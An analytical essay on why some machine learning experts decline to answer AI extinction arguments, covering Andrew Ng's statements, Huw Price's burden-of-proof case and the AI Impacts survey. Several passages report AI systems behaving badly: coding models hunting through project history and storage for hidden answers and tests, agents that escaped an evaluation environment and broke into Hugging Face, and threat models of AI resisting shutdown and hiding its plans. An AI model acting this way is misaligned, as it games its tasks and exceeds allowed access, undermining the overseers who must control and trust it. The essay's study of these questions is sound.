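# Reasons machine learning experts give for not engaging with AI extinction arguments

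## The extinction argument and what it means to decline to answer it

The extinction argument holds that sufficiently capable AI systems could pursue aims people did not intend, escape control and cause human extinction. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, disagree sharply about it. Some accept the argument, and some have published long replies to it. Others know the argument and think it is wrong, but choose not to answer it in detail. Several have explained why. Their reasons include that the argument is too vague to disprove and that a public debate would give it credibility it has not earned.

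Much of the record dates from after May 2023, when many leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement on extinction that drew many replies. The debate has since reached a wider audience. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), in the same week of September 2026 that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, spread online, millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put numbers on the risk of human extinction.

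### The argument in five steps

Writers cut the argument up differently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, need only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six. Five are enough to show where people part ways:

1. People build AI systems that plan and act in the world better than humans do.
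2. These systems end up with goals that differ from the ones their designers intended.
3. Having more resources and staying switched on helps with most goals, so the systems seek resources and resist shutdown.
4. People fail to correct the systems in time.
5. The systems take what humans need to live, or remove humans as an obstacle, and humanity dies out.

The argument concerns future systems. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, and that AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. Defenders of the argument see no reason for progress to stop before AI reaches that point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards extinction as the default outcome, makes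 its case in *The Problem*. One of its examples is AlphaGo Zero, a program that took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any human.

Coding models are an ordinary illustration of the claim about wrong goals. Developers want them to solve the real software problems they are trained on, but reward them for writing code that passes a set of tests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave current models hard problems in a setting where the answer could not leak, and nearly every model searched for it anyway. The models looked through the project's history for the fix that human programmers had later made. Some went on to the raw storage files behind that history, or searched the disk for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. Gui attributes this to a shortcut the models learned in training environments where answers did leak, and sees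 no sign of intelligence in it.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such failures scale to catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he grants that AI systems can pursue unintended goals, and cites a program that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. But he argues that many such examples depend on very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of failure the extinction argument needs. The first objection is somewhat weaker against Gui's models, which are not simple, but the second still holds because hunting for an answer key is a long way from harming anyone.

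The third step rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The thesis doesn't assume malice or a survival instinct. MIRI compares such an agent to a chess program, which captures pieces because doing so helps it win. Thorstad replies that the thesis treats several distinct claims as one. Power may help with most goals even if not every agent pursues it, and an agent may pursue some power without pursuing enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad says money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis more formally using decision theory. He finds that even when an agent's desires are picked at random, rationality biases it towards choices that leave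 less to chance and towards preserving the desires it has. This supports part of the thesis, but such a bias is much weaker than a drive to take over the world.

The last two steps of the argument go from an AI system with the wrong goals to human extinction. MIRI argues that a capable system would treat any attempt to change its goals or switch it off as an obstacle, and would behave well until humans could no longer defeat it. It would then put air, water, sunlight and land to other uses. Carlsmith concludes only that AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, a catastrophe that does not strictly require everyone to die.

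Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of the probabilities of the steps. For five steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Someone who gives every step a probability of 80 per cent ends up at about 33 per cent, and reaching 90 per cent requires roughly 98 per cent on each step. Carlsmith's total for his six premises was about 5 per cent by 2070 when he published, and he had raised it to more than 10 per cent by May 2022. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively. A critic only has to dispute one step, because lowering it to 1 per cent lowers the product to 1 per cent or less, whatever the probabilities of the other steps.

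### Four ways to respond

A researcher may not have heard the argument, which is different from declining to answer it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the term. Only about a tenth of the people Field approached replied, so the figure is rough. It also measures vocabulary, since 51 per cent of the respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the same idea.

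Other researchers have met it and dismiss it in a phrase. Field asked respondents what they found implausible in a short passage about AI, and one wrote: "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Brevity alone does not make a dismissal. Another respondent objected to forecasts that extend a trend line indefinitely, on the ground that the same reasoning about shrinking transistors would eventually yield transistors smaller than physics allows. That reply is also short, but it picks out an inference and gives a reason against it. (Both people were filling in a box on a survey form, and either might have said more if asked.)

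Declining to answer the extinction argument means knowing of it and choosing not to give a detailed rebuttal, with or without stating a reason. A one-phrase dismissal therefore counts as declining, but it gives readers little to examine. If a researcher says "I think this is wrong, and a proper answer would take me a month I do not have", readers can consider whether that reason is true and whether it justifies not giving a rebuttal.

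Declining to answer the extinction argument is only one of several ways experts in the field respond to it. Many have written detailed rebuttals that identify a premise or inference and give reasons against it. Thorstad's paper argues against instrumental convergence. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* disputes the final step, arguing that killing every last human would not be easy. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replies at length to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the critics think never clearly sets out its premises. Journals have published fewer such replies than magazines and blogs have. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found hardly any scholarly publications that developed the opposing case systematically.

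A good example of the detailed kind is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which appeared in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, who work at universities in Montreal, wrote it with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. They grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence, meaning an AI better than humans at almost any cognitive task, will arrive, but they deny that greater intelligence leads to the extinction of the less intelligent. They note that in the Late Devonian period the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants.

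Richards and colleagues argue that when one species does destroy another, it competes with it for resources, hunts it or ruins its habitat. AI does not compete with people for resources, they say, because people supply its energy, chips and buildings. A superintelligence would presumably notice this and keep its suppliers alive. To do without them, it would need fully automated mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making. Each step toward this would give people a chance to intervene, as would control over weapons. Richards and colleagues call extinction by AI unlikely but "not an impossibility", and object only to making it a global priority.

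Because these experts say which steps they reject, their critics can respond to those steps directly. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people, break into weapons systems and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They see more promise in the checkpoint before anyone builds such a system, but passing it safely requires people to recognise the danger and cooperate, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. I think either side could fairly say that AI's dependence on human labour counts against the extinction argument only while that dependence lasts.

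### Stated reasons and motives

A stated reason is what a researcher says justifies declining. A motive, such as money, standing, fear or lack of time, is what actually moves the person to speak or stay silent, whether or not anyone mentions it. The two can be the same, as when a busy person says they lack time. When they differ, both can still be real. A researcher may truthfully say that a full reply would take a month, and may also be glad of the excuse because colleagues would laugh at the topic.

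The *Noema* essay illustrates why the two need separate treatment. Richards and colleagues argue against controlling AI research the way nuclear weapons are controlled. Such controls would cost Google a great deal, so Agüera y Arcas, who works there, could have had a motive for opposing them, though nothing in the essay shows that it moved him. Even if it did, a reader doesn't need to know anything about his salary to investigate whether AI systems would still need people to run power plants and chip factories. Motives matter more when a reader has to take someone's word for a claim, such as "I have read this literature and there is nothing in it." An interest in the outcome is then a good reason to withhold some trust. Richards and colleagues assume that most people who raise the alarm about extinction are sincere.

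### Three questions to ask of a reason

Three questions help in judging a stated reason for not engaging. Does it bear on whether the argument is sound, or only on how to spend time? Would the person have the same reason even if the argument were sound? Does the person apply it to comparable claims?

Mathematics offers an old example of declining to examine arguments. On 3 May 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris resolved to stop examining attempts to square the circle, that is, to construct with ruler and compass a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l’Académie* (Jacob, 2005) traces the decision through the Academy's manuscripts. The Academy had received more than three hundred such papers since 1686. The decision was finally prompted by the second attempt of a valet of the Duke of Orléans, whose calculations made π equal to 256/81,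 or about 3.16. The Academy gave four main reasons for its refusal: James Gregory and Isaac Newton had offered proofs that a related problem was impossible; seventy years of experience showed that criticism never persuaded the circle-squarers; a false rumour of a large prize kept the papers coming; and the obsession was ruining families.

Only the appeal to Gregory and Newton bears on whether anyone can square the circle. It does so indirectly, because their proofs dealt with arbitrary slices of a circle and the Academy had to extend the conclusion to the whole. The other reasons concern time and human welfare, but they could still justify the refusal, since time is scarce and the Academy would have missed only a theorem if it was mistaken. When a mistake could do more harm, saving time is a weaker justification for refusing, although Richards and colleagues warn that the size of a possible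 disaster settles nothing without considering its probability.

Now suppose that one of the three hundred papers had been correct. The academicians would have been just as tired of arguing with the authors of the rest. Probability theory makes the point exact: on hearing a reason, a listener should multiply the odds that the argument is sound by

P(reason | argument sound) / P(reason | argument unsound)

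If the reason is equally likely in both cases, the ratio is one and the odds don't change. A valid proof of impossibility is different, because it could not exist if the construction were possible. The long run of failed papers was also some evidence about the next paper, but the authors' stubbornness was not. The Academy was right about the circle, but the proof came only in the nineteenth century, when Ferdinand Lindemann showed that π is transcendental, which rules out the construction.

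A reason for declining to answer an argument can be well founded even if it has no bearing on whether the argument is true. In the 1720s Jacques Mathulon, a doctor in Lyon, staked nearly three thousand gold coins on his squaring of the circle. The academician François Nicole pointed out the error in print in 1727, but Mathulon remained unconvinced, and a court had to make him pay. The Academy's worry about public order is less well founded, since only about ten of the roughly 150 authors Jacob identified behaved unreasonably in defence of their work.

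The Academy was consistent. It extended the ban to attempts to trisect an angle and to perpetual motion machines, which had the same history of confident authors and failed designs. If it had rejected circle-squarings by valets but kept reading those by dukes, its complaint about wasted time would have looked like a pretext, and it would have been reasonable to look for the real motive.

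## Andrew Ng's reason, that the argument is too vague to disprove

Andrew Ng complains that the extinction argument is too vague to disprove. The Paris Academy, by contrast, faced an exact claim, and a closely related claim had been disproved. Ng is a professor at Stanford who helped start Google Brain, an AI research project at Google, and co-founded the online education company Coursera. He has been answering questions about AI and extinction since at least 2015, and his reasons for rejecting the worry have changed over that time.

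### What Ng said between 2015 and 2026

In February 2015 a reporter asked Ng, who was then working for the Chinese search company Baidu, about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng compares working against evil AI to working against overpopulation on Mars. He thought either might be a pressing problem in a few hundred years, but he saw no productive way to work on it yet. He also suspected that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had read far more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. Fortune (2016) reported that a year later he said he did not object to a committee studying the question, "but I don't want to be on it".

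The question came up again in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was 22 words long and gave no argument. More than 350 researchers, engineers, executives and others signed it, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. Ng replied the following week in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), a letter to readers of his newsletter The Batch. He wrote that he respected signers such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern machine learning, but did not understand how AI could lead to extinction. He felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, and promised to talk to people who had thought about the danger and report back.

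In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in The Batch in October 2023, Ng described the worries of people he had consulted. They feared that someone would use AI to make a bioweapon, or that an AI system would wipe out humanity unintentionally, as humans have wiped out other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they boiled down to "it could happen". He said he could not prove that it wouldn't, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead space aliens to find us and kill us. He added that some people who warn of these dangers have a financial incentive to do so, though he thought many were sincere. Ng did not name the people he spoke to or set out their reasoning, so readers can't tell whether their arguments were vague or only his summary was.

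Two months later he submitted evidence to a US Senate forum. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he repeats the point about proving a negative and then makes just the kind of estimate that he had made sound hopeless. He splits an AI takeover into three steps and gives each a probability:

- A leading AI system picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
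- Other leading AI systems fail to identify it and stop it: less than 1 in 100.
- The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, for instance through nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplying these gives a chance of at most 1 in 10 million over the next hundred years. Ng calls the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but he believes the risk is "vanishingly small". The calculation is a short but detailed rebuttal, so Ng only partly belongs among the researchers who decline to answer the argument.

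His statements in 2026 are shorter and firmer. In a March letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction but deeply disagrees with them. In a later letter in The Batch, he accepts that AI's growing ability to find flaws in software is a legitimate risk, and contrasts it with "science-fiction narratives" about extinction. In September he told Bloomberg TV that such warnings were "much more science fiction than science", as Constantin reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026). In the most recent account, RT en Español's *Pionero de la IA despeja todas las dudas sobre el 'apocalipsis digital'* (2026), he says that AI poses no significant existential risk. RT is a Russian state broadcaster, and its article summarizes an interview he gave to The Economist.

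That is a stronger claim than the one he made in October 2023. If an argument is too vague to assess, the natural response is to suspend judgement. To conclude that there is no significant risk, Ng needs either the estimate he gave the Senate or a strong presumption that such claims are false.

### Remoteness and vagueness

Ng's statements mix four claims: extinction from AI is far off, nobody has specified how it would happen, nobody can test the prediction, and the people who warn of it have to prove it. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the rest.

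The remoteness of a risk is a reason to work on something else, but it has no bearing on whether the argument is sound, and it can stop being true as AI advances. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that by September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were talking openly about the arrival of AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what their designers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Even someone who rejects Hubinger's figure could think the comparison with Mars is out of date. Ng no longer relies on it, since his estimate for the Senate covers the coming century and its low total comes from other steps.

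The comparison had a weakness even in 2015. A distant problem needs early work if solving it would take longer than the warning time. There would be plenty of warning before Mars became overcrowded, because people would have to settle there first. People disagree about whether there would be as much warning of danger from AI.

Ng's charge of vagueness is fair for the two scenarios he reports, but less fair for the written versions of the argument. Carlsmith had published his six premises, with a probability for each, two years before Ng's letters. Malo Bourgon took part in the same Senate forum as Ng, and *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) sets out why people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI systems.

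Even a full version of the argument usually doesn't specify exactly how everyone would die. This doesn't make the conclusion less probable, because "AI kills everyone with a virus" is one way that "AI kills everyone somehow" could happen, so it cannot be more probable. A beginner playing a grandmaster can predict the loss without predicting the moves. But that prediction relies on grandmasters' record of beating beginners. No AI system has a record of defeating humanity, so anyone who leaves out the mechanism needs some other reason to expect the outcome.

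Ng's complaint is legitimate. If a critic shows that the virus would not work, proponents may reply that the AI would use nuclear weapons instead, and this can repeat indefinitely. A critic can avoid this by disputing a step that every route to extinction needs, as Ng does when he says that other AI systems would detect a rogue one and stop it.

His estimate has the opposite fault. It is so specific that it covers only one route, and the total risk is at least as large as the risk from the most likely route. Ng recognises this and asks for similar exercises on other scenarios. The steps in his estimate also affect each other. A system able to plan the end of humanity would presumably be better than most at hiding, so the chance that other systems miss its plan may be well above 1 per cent. Because the steps multiply, modest changes to each can greatly change the total. If all three were 10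 per cent, the total would be 1 in 1,000, which is ten thousand times Ng's figure.

### Which premises can be tested

Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, and Ng cannot prove that AI will never cause it. But he would be unable to prove this whether or not the extinction argument is sound, so his inability is not evidence either way. He also does not need a proof. Engineers cannot prove that a bridge will never fall, so they test its parts and loads until they can show that a collapse is improbable enough.

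The comparison with space aliens fails here because companies build AI systems and can test them every day, while nobody has an alien to examine. Researchers can check whether today's systems pursue aims their designers did not intend, as Gui did with coding models. They can put a system in a closed environment and see whether it looks for a way out or interferes with attempts to switch it off. They can also run drills to find out how quickly people notice such behavior. They cannot directly test whether a far more capable system would behave the same way, or whether it could kill everyone, so they have to extrapolate.

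In July 2026 an accident tested several of these premises. OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents hacked their way out of their controlled environment (Kahn, 2026). They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach dates the first recovered action to 9 July. The agents reached Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July and had carried out 17,613 recorded actions by the time the company cut them off on 13 July.

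Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the attack. When the company published the disclosure on 16 July, it had stopped the attack and told law enforcement but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The incident is evidence for some of the extinction argument's early steps, because the agents left the place where their developers meant to keep them and gained access that nobody had given them. Fortune (2026) called it a tangible example of AI doing things that would count as crimes if a person did them. The incident also weakens one of Ng's reasons for his figure of 1 in 1,000, that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law and do no harm. If these agents knew that, they acted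 as they did anyway. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 471* that he was most alarmed by how the agents communicated and by their selflessness, and that he had become more worried that humans could lose a conflict with machines.

The incident supports Ng's view that others would notice. Hugging Face's own AI tools flagged the intrusion, and the company ended it after about two and a half days, without knowing who was behind it. According to the extinction argument, people would one day fail to make this kind of correction.

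Breaking into a company's servers does not show that the agents had lasting goals of their own, that they would have fought a shutdown, or that they wished anyone harm. It is also very far from killing eight billion people. Many people who reject the extinction argument would have expected a security failure like this sooner or later. The incident should therefore raise confidence that agents cross boundaries to finish a task much more than it raises confidence that AI will cause extinction.

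Ng treats the episode as an engineering problem. In the interview that RT en Español summarises, he says AI becomes safer with each problem that people find, much as commercial aviation did. This is a good argument about failures that leave people alive to investigate them. After a plane crash, investigators study the wreckage and manufacturers change the design. MIRI fears a system that behaves well until humans can no longer defeat it. The serious failure would then come without smaller ones to learn from. The failures so far have been small, as Ng would predict.

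### Who has to prove what

In his remark about aliens, Ng also assumes that people who warn of a danger must establish it, and that everyone else may ignore it until they do. This is a sensible default for most claims, but Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, disputes it for possible disasters. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in the journal Nature, not to Ng, but his argument applies to both.

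Price points to ordinary institutions that place the burden of proof on the side whose mistakes would do more harm. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending one real case home could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. Wrongly dismissing an extinction threat from AI would do far more harm than investigating one that turned out not to exist, so the heavier burden falls on those who want to dismiss it.

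Price makes a very rough comparison with commercial flying to judge how much risk to the species is acceptable. About 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year come to roughly one accident per 10 million flights, which he suggests as a crude upper limit. Ng happened to give the Senate the same number two months later, although Price's figure is a risk per flight and Ng's is a risk per century.

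Price also asks critics to allow for the chance that they are wrong, which could make the risk much higher than Ng's estimate. Suppose Ng were 99 per cent sure of his figure, and that if he were wrong the true risk would be 1 in 100. The overall risk would then be about 1 in 10,000, a thousand times his estimate. Price's precedent for an error of that size is the space shuttle. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing one, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed after the Challenger disaster put the risk at about 1 in 100.

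Under Price's principle, the extinction argument needs less support to deserve scrutiny, but that doesn't make it more likely to be right. The principle also doesn't justify every precaution. A month of reading is a small commitment, whereas a licensing system for AI models could be expensive, and mistakes in it would also hurt people. Bengio goes further than Price in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, arguing that uncertainty about such large risks calls for precaution.

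Ng and Price disagree less about scrutiny than they seem to. Ng asked the Senate to fund government agencies that would write out realistic disaster scenarios and estimate the odds of each, and in 2016 he was also happy for a committee to exist. He has mostly objected to doing the work himself and to regulation before the results are known. That is a reasonable position for one researcher, as long as somebody competent does join the committee. Ng also runs a fund that invests in AI companies, so light regulation would suit him, but that doesn't affect the merits of his case for studying the odds.

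### A rule for when to look

Price's principle can be written as a rule. Scrutinise an argument when

p × L × r > C

where p is the chance that the argument is right, L is the loss if it is, r is the share of that loss that the scrutiny would avert, and C is what the scrutiny costs. Dividing C by L × r gives the break-even value of p, above which looking is worthwhile.

For illustration, let C be $40,000, perhaps two months of a senior researcher's time, and let L be $8 quadrillion, which is eight billion lives at $1 million each. Let r be one in a billion, since one more person's careful reading would probably change very little. Then L × r is $8 million, and the break-even p is 40,000 / 8,000,000, or 0.5 per cent. Carlsmith's estimate is well above that, and Ng's is far below it.

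Nobody knows r, however, and the answer swings wildly with it:

| Share of the loss averted (r) | Break-even chance that the argument is right (p) |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0005% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 5% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 50% |
| 1 in a trillion | None: the cost exceeds the benefit even if the argument is certainly right |

Ng's comparison with Mars is best understood as a claim about r. When he said in 2015 that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, he was in effect treating r as close to zero, and at that value no probability of disaster would justify his time. A researcher who thinks this can decline to study the extinction argument without thinking it false. They should then say that they cannot help, because that claim is easier to check than the claim that the argument is vague.

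Economists make similar calculations about AI risk as a whole and face similar problems. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, praises one such paper for addressing an important problem despite a lack of data, but notes huge uncertainty about the quantities in it.

The rule also leaves out what scrutiny is worth if the extinction argument is wrong. Ng says that fear of extinction is putting students off careers in AI and may distract Congress from products that are actually risky. If so, a rebuttal that reassured them would have some value B, and the condition becomes

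p × L × r + (1 − p) × B > C

With B above $40,000, writing the rebuttal would pay even if p were zero. So Ng's own account of the harm gives him a reason to publish more than a short estimate, provided that the people he wants to reassure would read it and change their minds.

### Pascal's mugging

A rule that multiplies a risk's probability by an enormous loss is open to an old objection. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fortune. The passer-by doesn't believe him, so the stranger raises the sum until even a tiny chance of payment outweighs the contents of the wallet. The name comes from Blaise Pascal, who argued that an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God's existence at almost any odds. If huge stakes can outweigh such low odds, the rule seems to require researchers to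 study every wild claim that involves a large enough loss, including Ng's example of aliens.

The objection is decisive if L is infinite. Any p above zero would then justify scrutiny, but any rival claim that the opposite course of action risks an infinite loss would pass the same test, so the calculation gives no guidance. The calculation does give guidance when L is finite. At Ng's probability of 1 in 10 million, and with r at one in a billion, the expected benefit of scrutiny in the example is 80 cents, against a cost of $40,000, so someone who accepts Ng's numbers can reasonably decline.

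The mugger's trick also depends on his being free to name any sum. He can easily add a zero, but that makes his promise less believable, so p should fall as L rises, and the product need not grow. People who warn of extinction did not choose the size of the world's population. But some of them also count everyone who might live in the future, which makes L larger by many orders of magnitude. The break-even probability then becomes so small that nobody could tell a good estimate from a bad one, and the objection regains much of its strength.

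Ng gives a reason to distrust such tiny probabilities, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people asked about the chance of a tsunami picture one and overestimate the chance. Survey respondents might well put a one-in-a-billion risk at one in a thousand. This is a good reason not to apply the rule when p is tiny, but it is a weaker objection to estimates like Hubinger's 10 per cent, which would have to be twenty times too high to fall to the break-even point in the example.

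Wild claims also compete for researchers' time, so a claim that passes the threshold doesn't deserve attention before those that pass it by more. The alien claim has a low r as well as a low p, because nobody can call back radio waves that have already been sent. A researcher could also examine the extinction argument in stages, spending a day on the best written version before deciding whether to spend two months, and stopping early if a premise failed.

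## Researchers who refused or regretted a survey because its questions assumed the answer

Ng asked the Senate to pay for estimates of the odds of disaster. Two months earlier, in October 2023, the research group AI Impacts had asked AI researchers for their guesses. It emailed 20,066 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offered them $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and received 2,778 responses. Half of the respondents gave a probability of 5 per cent or more to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the results in January 2024. Headlines that month said researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity, and left out disempowerment.

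Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes interviews with three people AI Impacts invited to take its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He said many were written "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. He thought almost any result could support an alarming conclusion under that assumption. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objected that the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism or saying what the AI could do and when, and he worried that such speculation draws attention from more urgent problems.

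Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, did not reply to the AI Impacts survey because she generally ignores emails from strangers who want her to do more work, so the wording of the questions was presumably not the reason. But she suspected that the results would be skewed towards junior researchers, because people with full inboxes would be less likely to answer, and she noted that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences.

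Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. Some critics were also suspicious of the group's funders. Several of them support effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources and has funded much work on AI extinction risk. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to the extinction argument. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she adds that she has little reason to please anyone because money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias.

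### How a question can assume the answer

Some questions cannot be answered directly without accepting a premise, such as whether a man has stopped cheating at cards. Dietterich objected to wording such as "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." AI Impacts defined HLMI, or high-level machine intelligence, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question then had respondents divide 100 per cent among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst.

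This is fairer than the question about cards, because it states the assumption openly and asks people to accept it only for the sake of argument. Anyone can say what they would do if it rained on Saturday without predicting rain. The trouble starts when somebody reports the answer and drops the assumption. Suppose a researcher sees a 20 per cent chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does. The probability of disaster by this route is then

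0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

or 2 per cent, yet the researcher would count among the people who answered 5 per cent or more.

The headline figure, however, came from a separate question about extinction, which AI Impacts asked in three randomly assigned versions. The most common version began "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" and went on to mention disempowerment. Its wording doesn't include the premise that HLMI will exist, and someone who finds the whole idea absurd can enter zero.

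The assumption does not seem to have raised the estimates. The median was 5 per cent for both questions, and the mean was 9 per cent with the assumption and 16.2 per cent without it. One likely reason for the lower mean is that respondents to the question with the assumption had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, which left less for the worst one.

Van Erven complained that the question left out the mechanism. Another version was more specific, asking only about extinction caused by human inability to control advanced AI. That cannot be more probable than extinction from AI in general, yet 51 per cent of the people who saw this version answered 10 per cent or more, against 47 per cent for the general version. The gap is small and different people answered each version, but a survey that described the mechanism in more detail might have produced even higher numbers.

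An experiment that Grace and colleagues cite gives better support to Dietterich's suspicion of the framing. Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about extinction from AI in two ways. One group first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Its estimates were nearly a million times lower than the other group's. Asking for a percentage may suggest to people that the answer is at least 1 per cent. Grace replies that only one study has found this effect, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would round to 0 or 1, not to 5. That is reasonable, but testing the lightning version on AI researchers would be a better answer.

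Dietterich could also fairly have complained that the question about HLMI was the only one in the survey that respondents could not skip. Anyone who rejected its assumption had to answer anyway or leave the survey. AI Impacts could easily have added a box marked "I don't accept the assumption".

### Refusing a question and refusing a subject

Someone who rejects a loaded question may still be willing to discuss the subject, especially if they suggest a better way to study it. Dietterich, for example, wanted funding for research that would "carefully assess each risk and benefit", and said he had liked some of the survey's questions.

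Dietterich doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully. Many of them have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, as Field found of AI experts generally. The organisers hadn't asked for careful analysis either. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a very similar questionnaire, told people to "just give us your current best guesses". Respondents didn't have to give reasons for their predictions, so Dietterich was declining to provide an estimate rather than a rebuttal.

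His reason justifies refusing the survey, but it would be just as good if the extinction argument were sound. It is therefore not evidence against the argument, and he did not offer it as such.

Grace concedes much of this, writing that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and that more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact figures. She still defends collecting the predictions, because people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and because policymakers have to bet on guesses about the future anyway. Her first reason is stronger, since it holds even if the respondents' predictions are wrong, as long as they are sincere. She and Dietterich want much the same next step, but he thinks the poll hinders it, while she thinks the poll shows why it is needed.

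### What refusals do to the evidence

When people refuse a survey, readers know less about what the whole group thinks. Let r be the share of invitees who responded, s the share of respondents who gave 5 per cent or more, and u the share of everyone else who would have done so. Then the share among all invitees is

r × s + (1 − r) × u

About 14 per cent of those invited responded, and half of them gave 5 per cent or more. Nobody knows how many of the other 86 per cent would have done the same. If every respondent answered the question, the share among all invitees could be anywhere from about 7 per cent, if no nonrespondents would have, to about 93 per cent, if all of them would have.

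Very few respondents avoided the question: 2,637 of the 2,778 answered one of its three versions. Grace and colleagues put the response rate at 15 per cent after excluding 1,607 emails that bounced, but this hardly narrows the range.

The two extremes would require a surprisingly large difference between people who responded and people who didn't. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the results, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked a critic how large the bias might be. The table shows how much more willing to respond the worried researchers (those who answered 5 per cent or more) would have to be than the others for their true share to fall below half.

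| How much likelier the worried were to respond | True share of worried invitees | Response rate of the worried | Response rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 50% | 14% | 14% |
| 1.5 times | 40% | 17% | 12% |
| 2 times | 33% | 21% | 10% |
| 3 times | 25% | 28% | 9% |
| 9 times | 10% | 69% | 8% |

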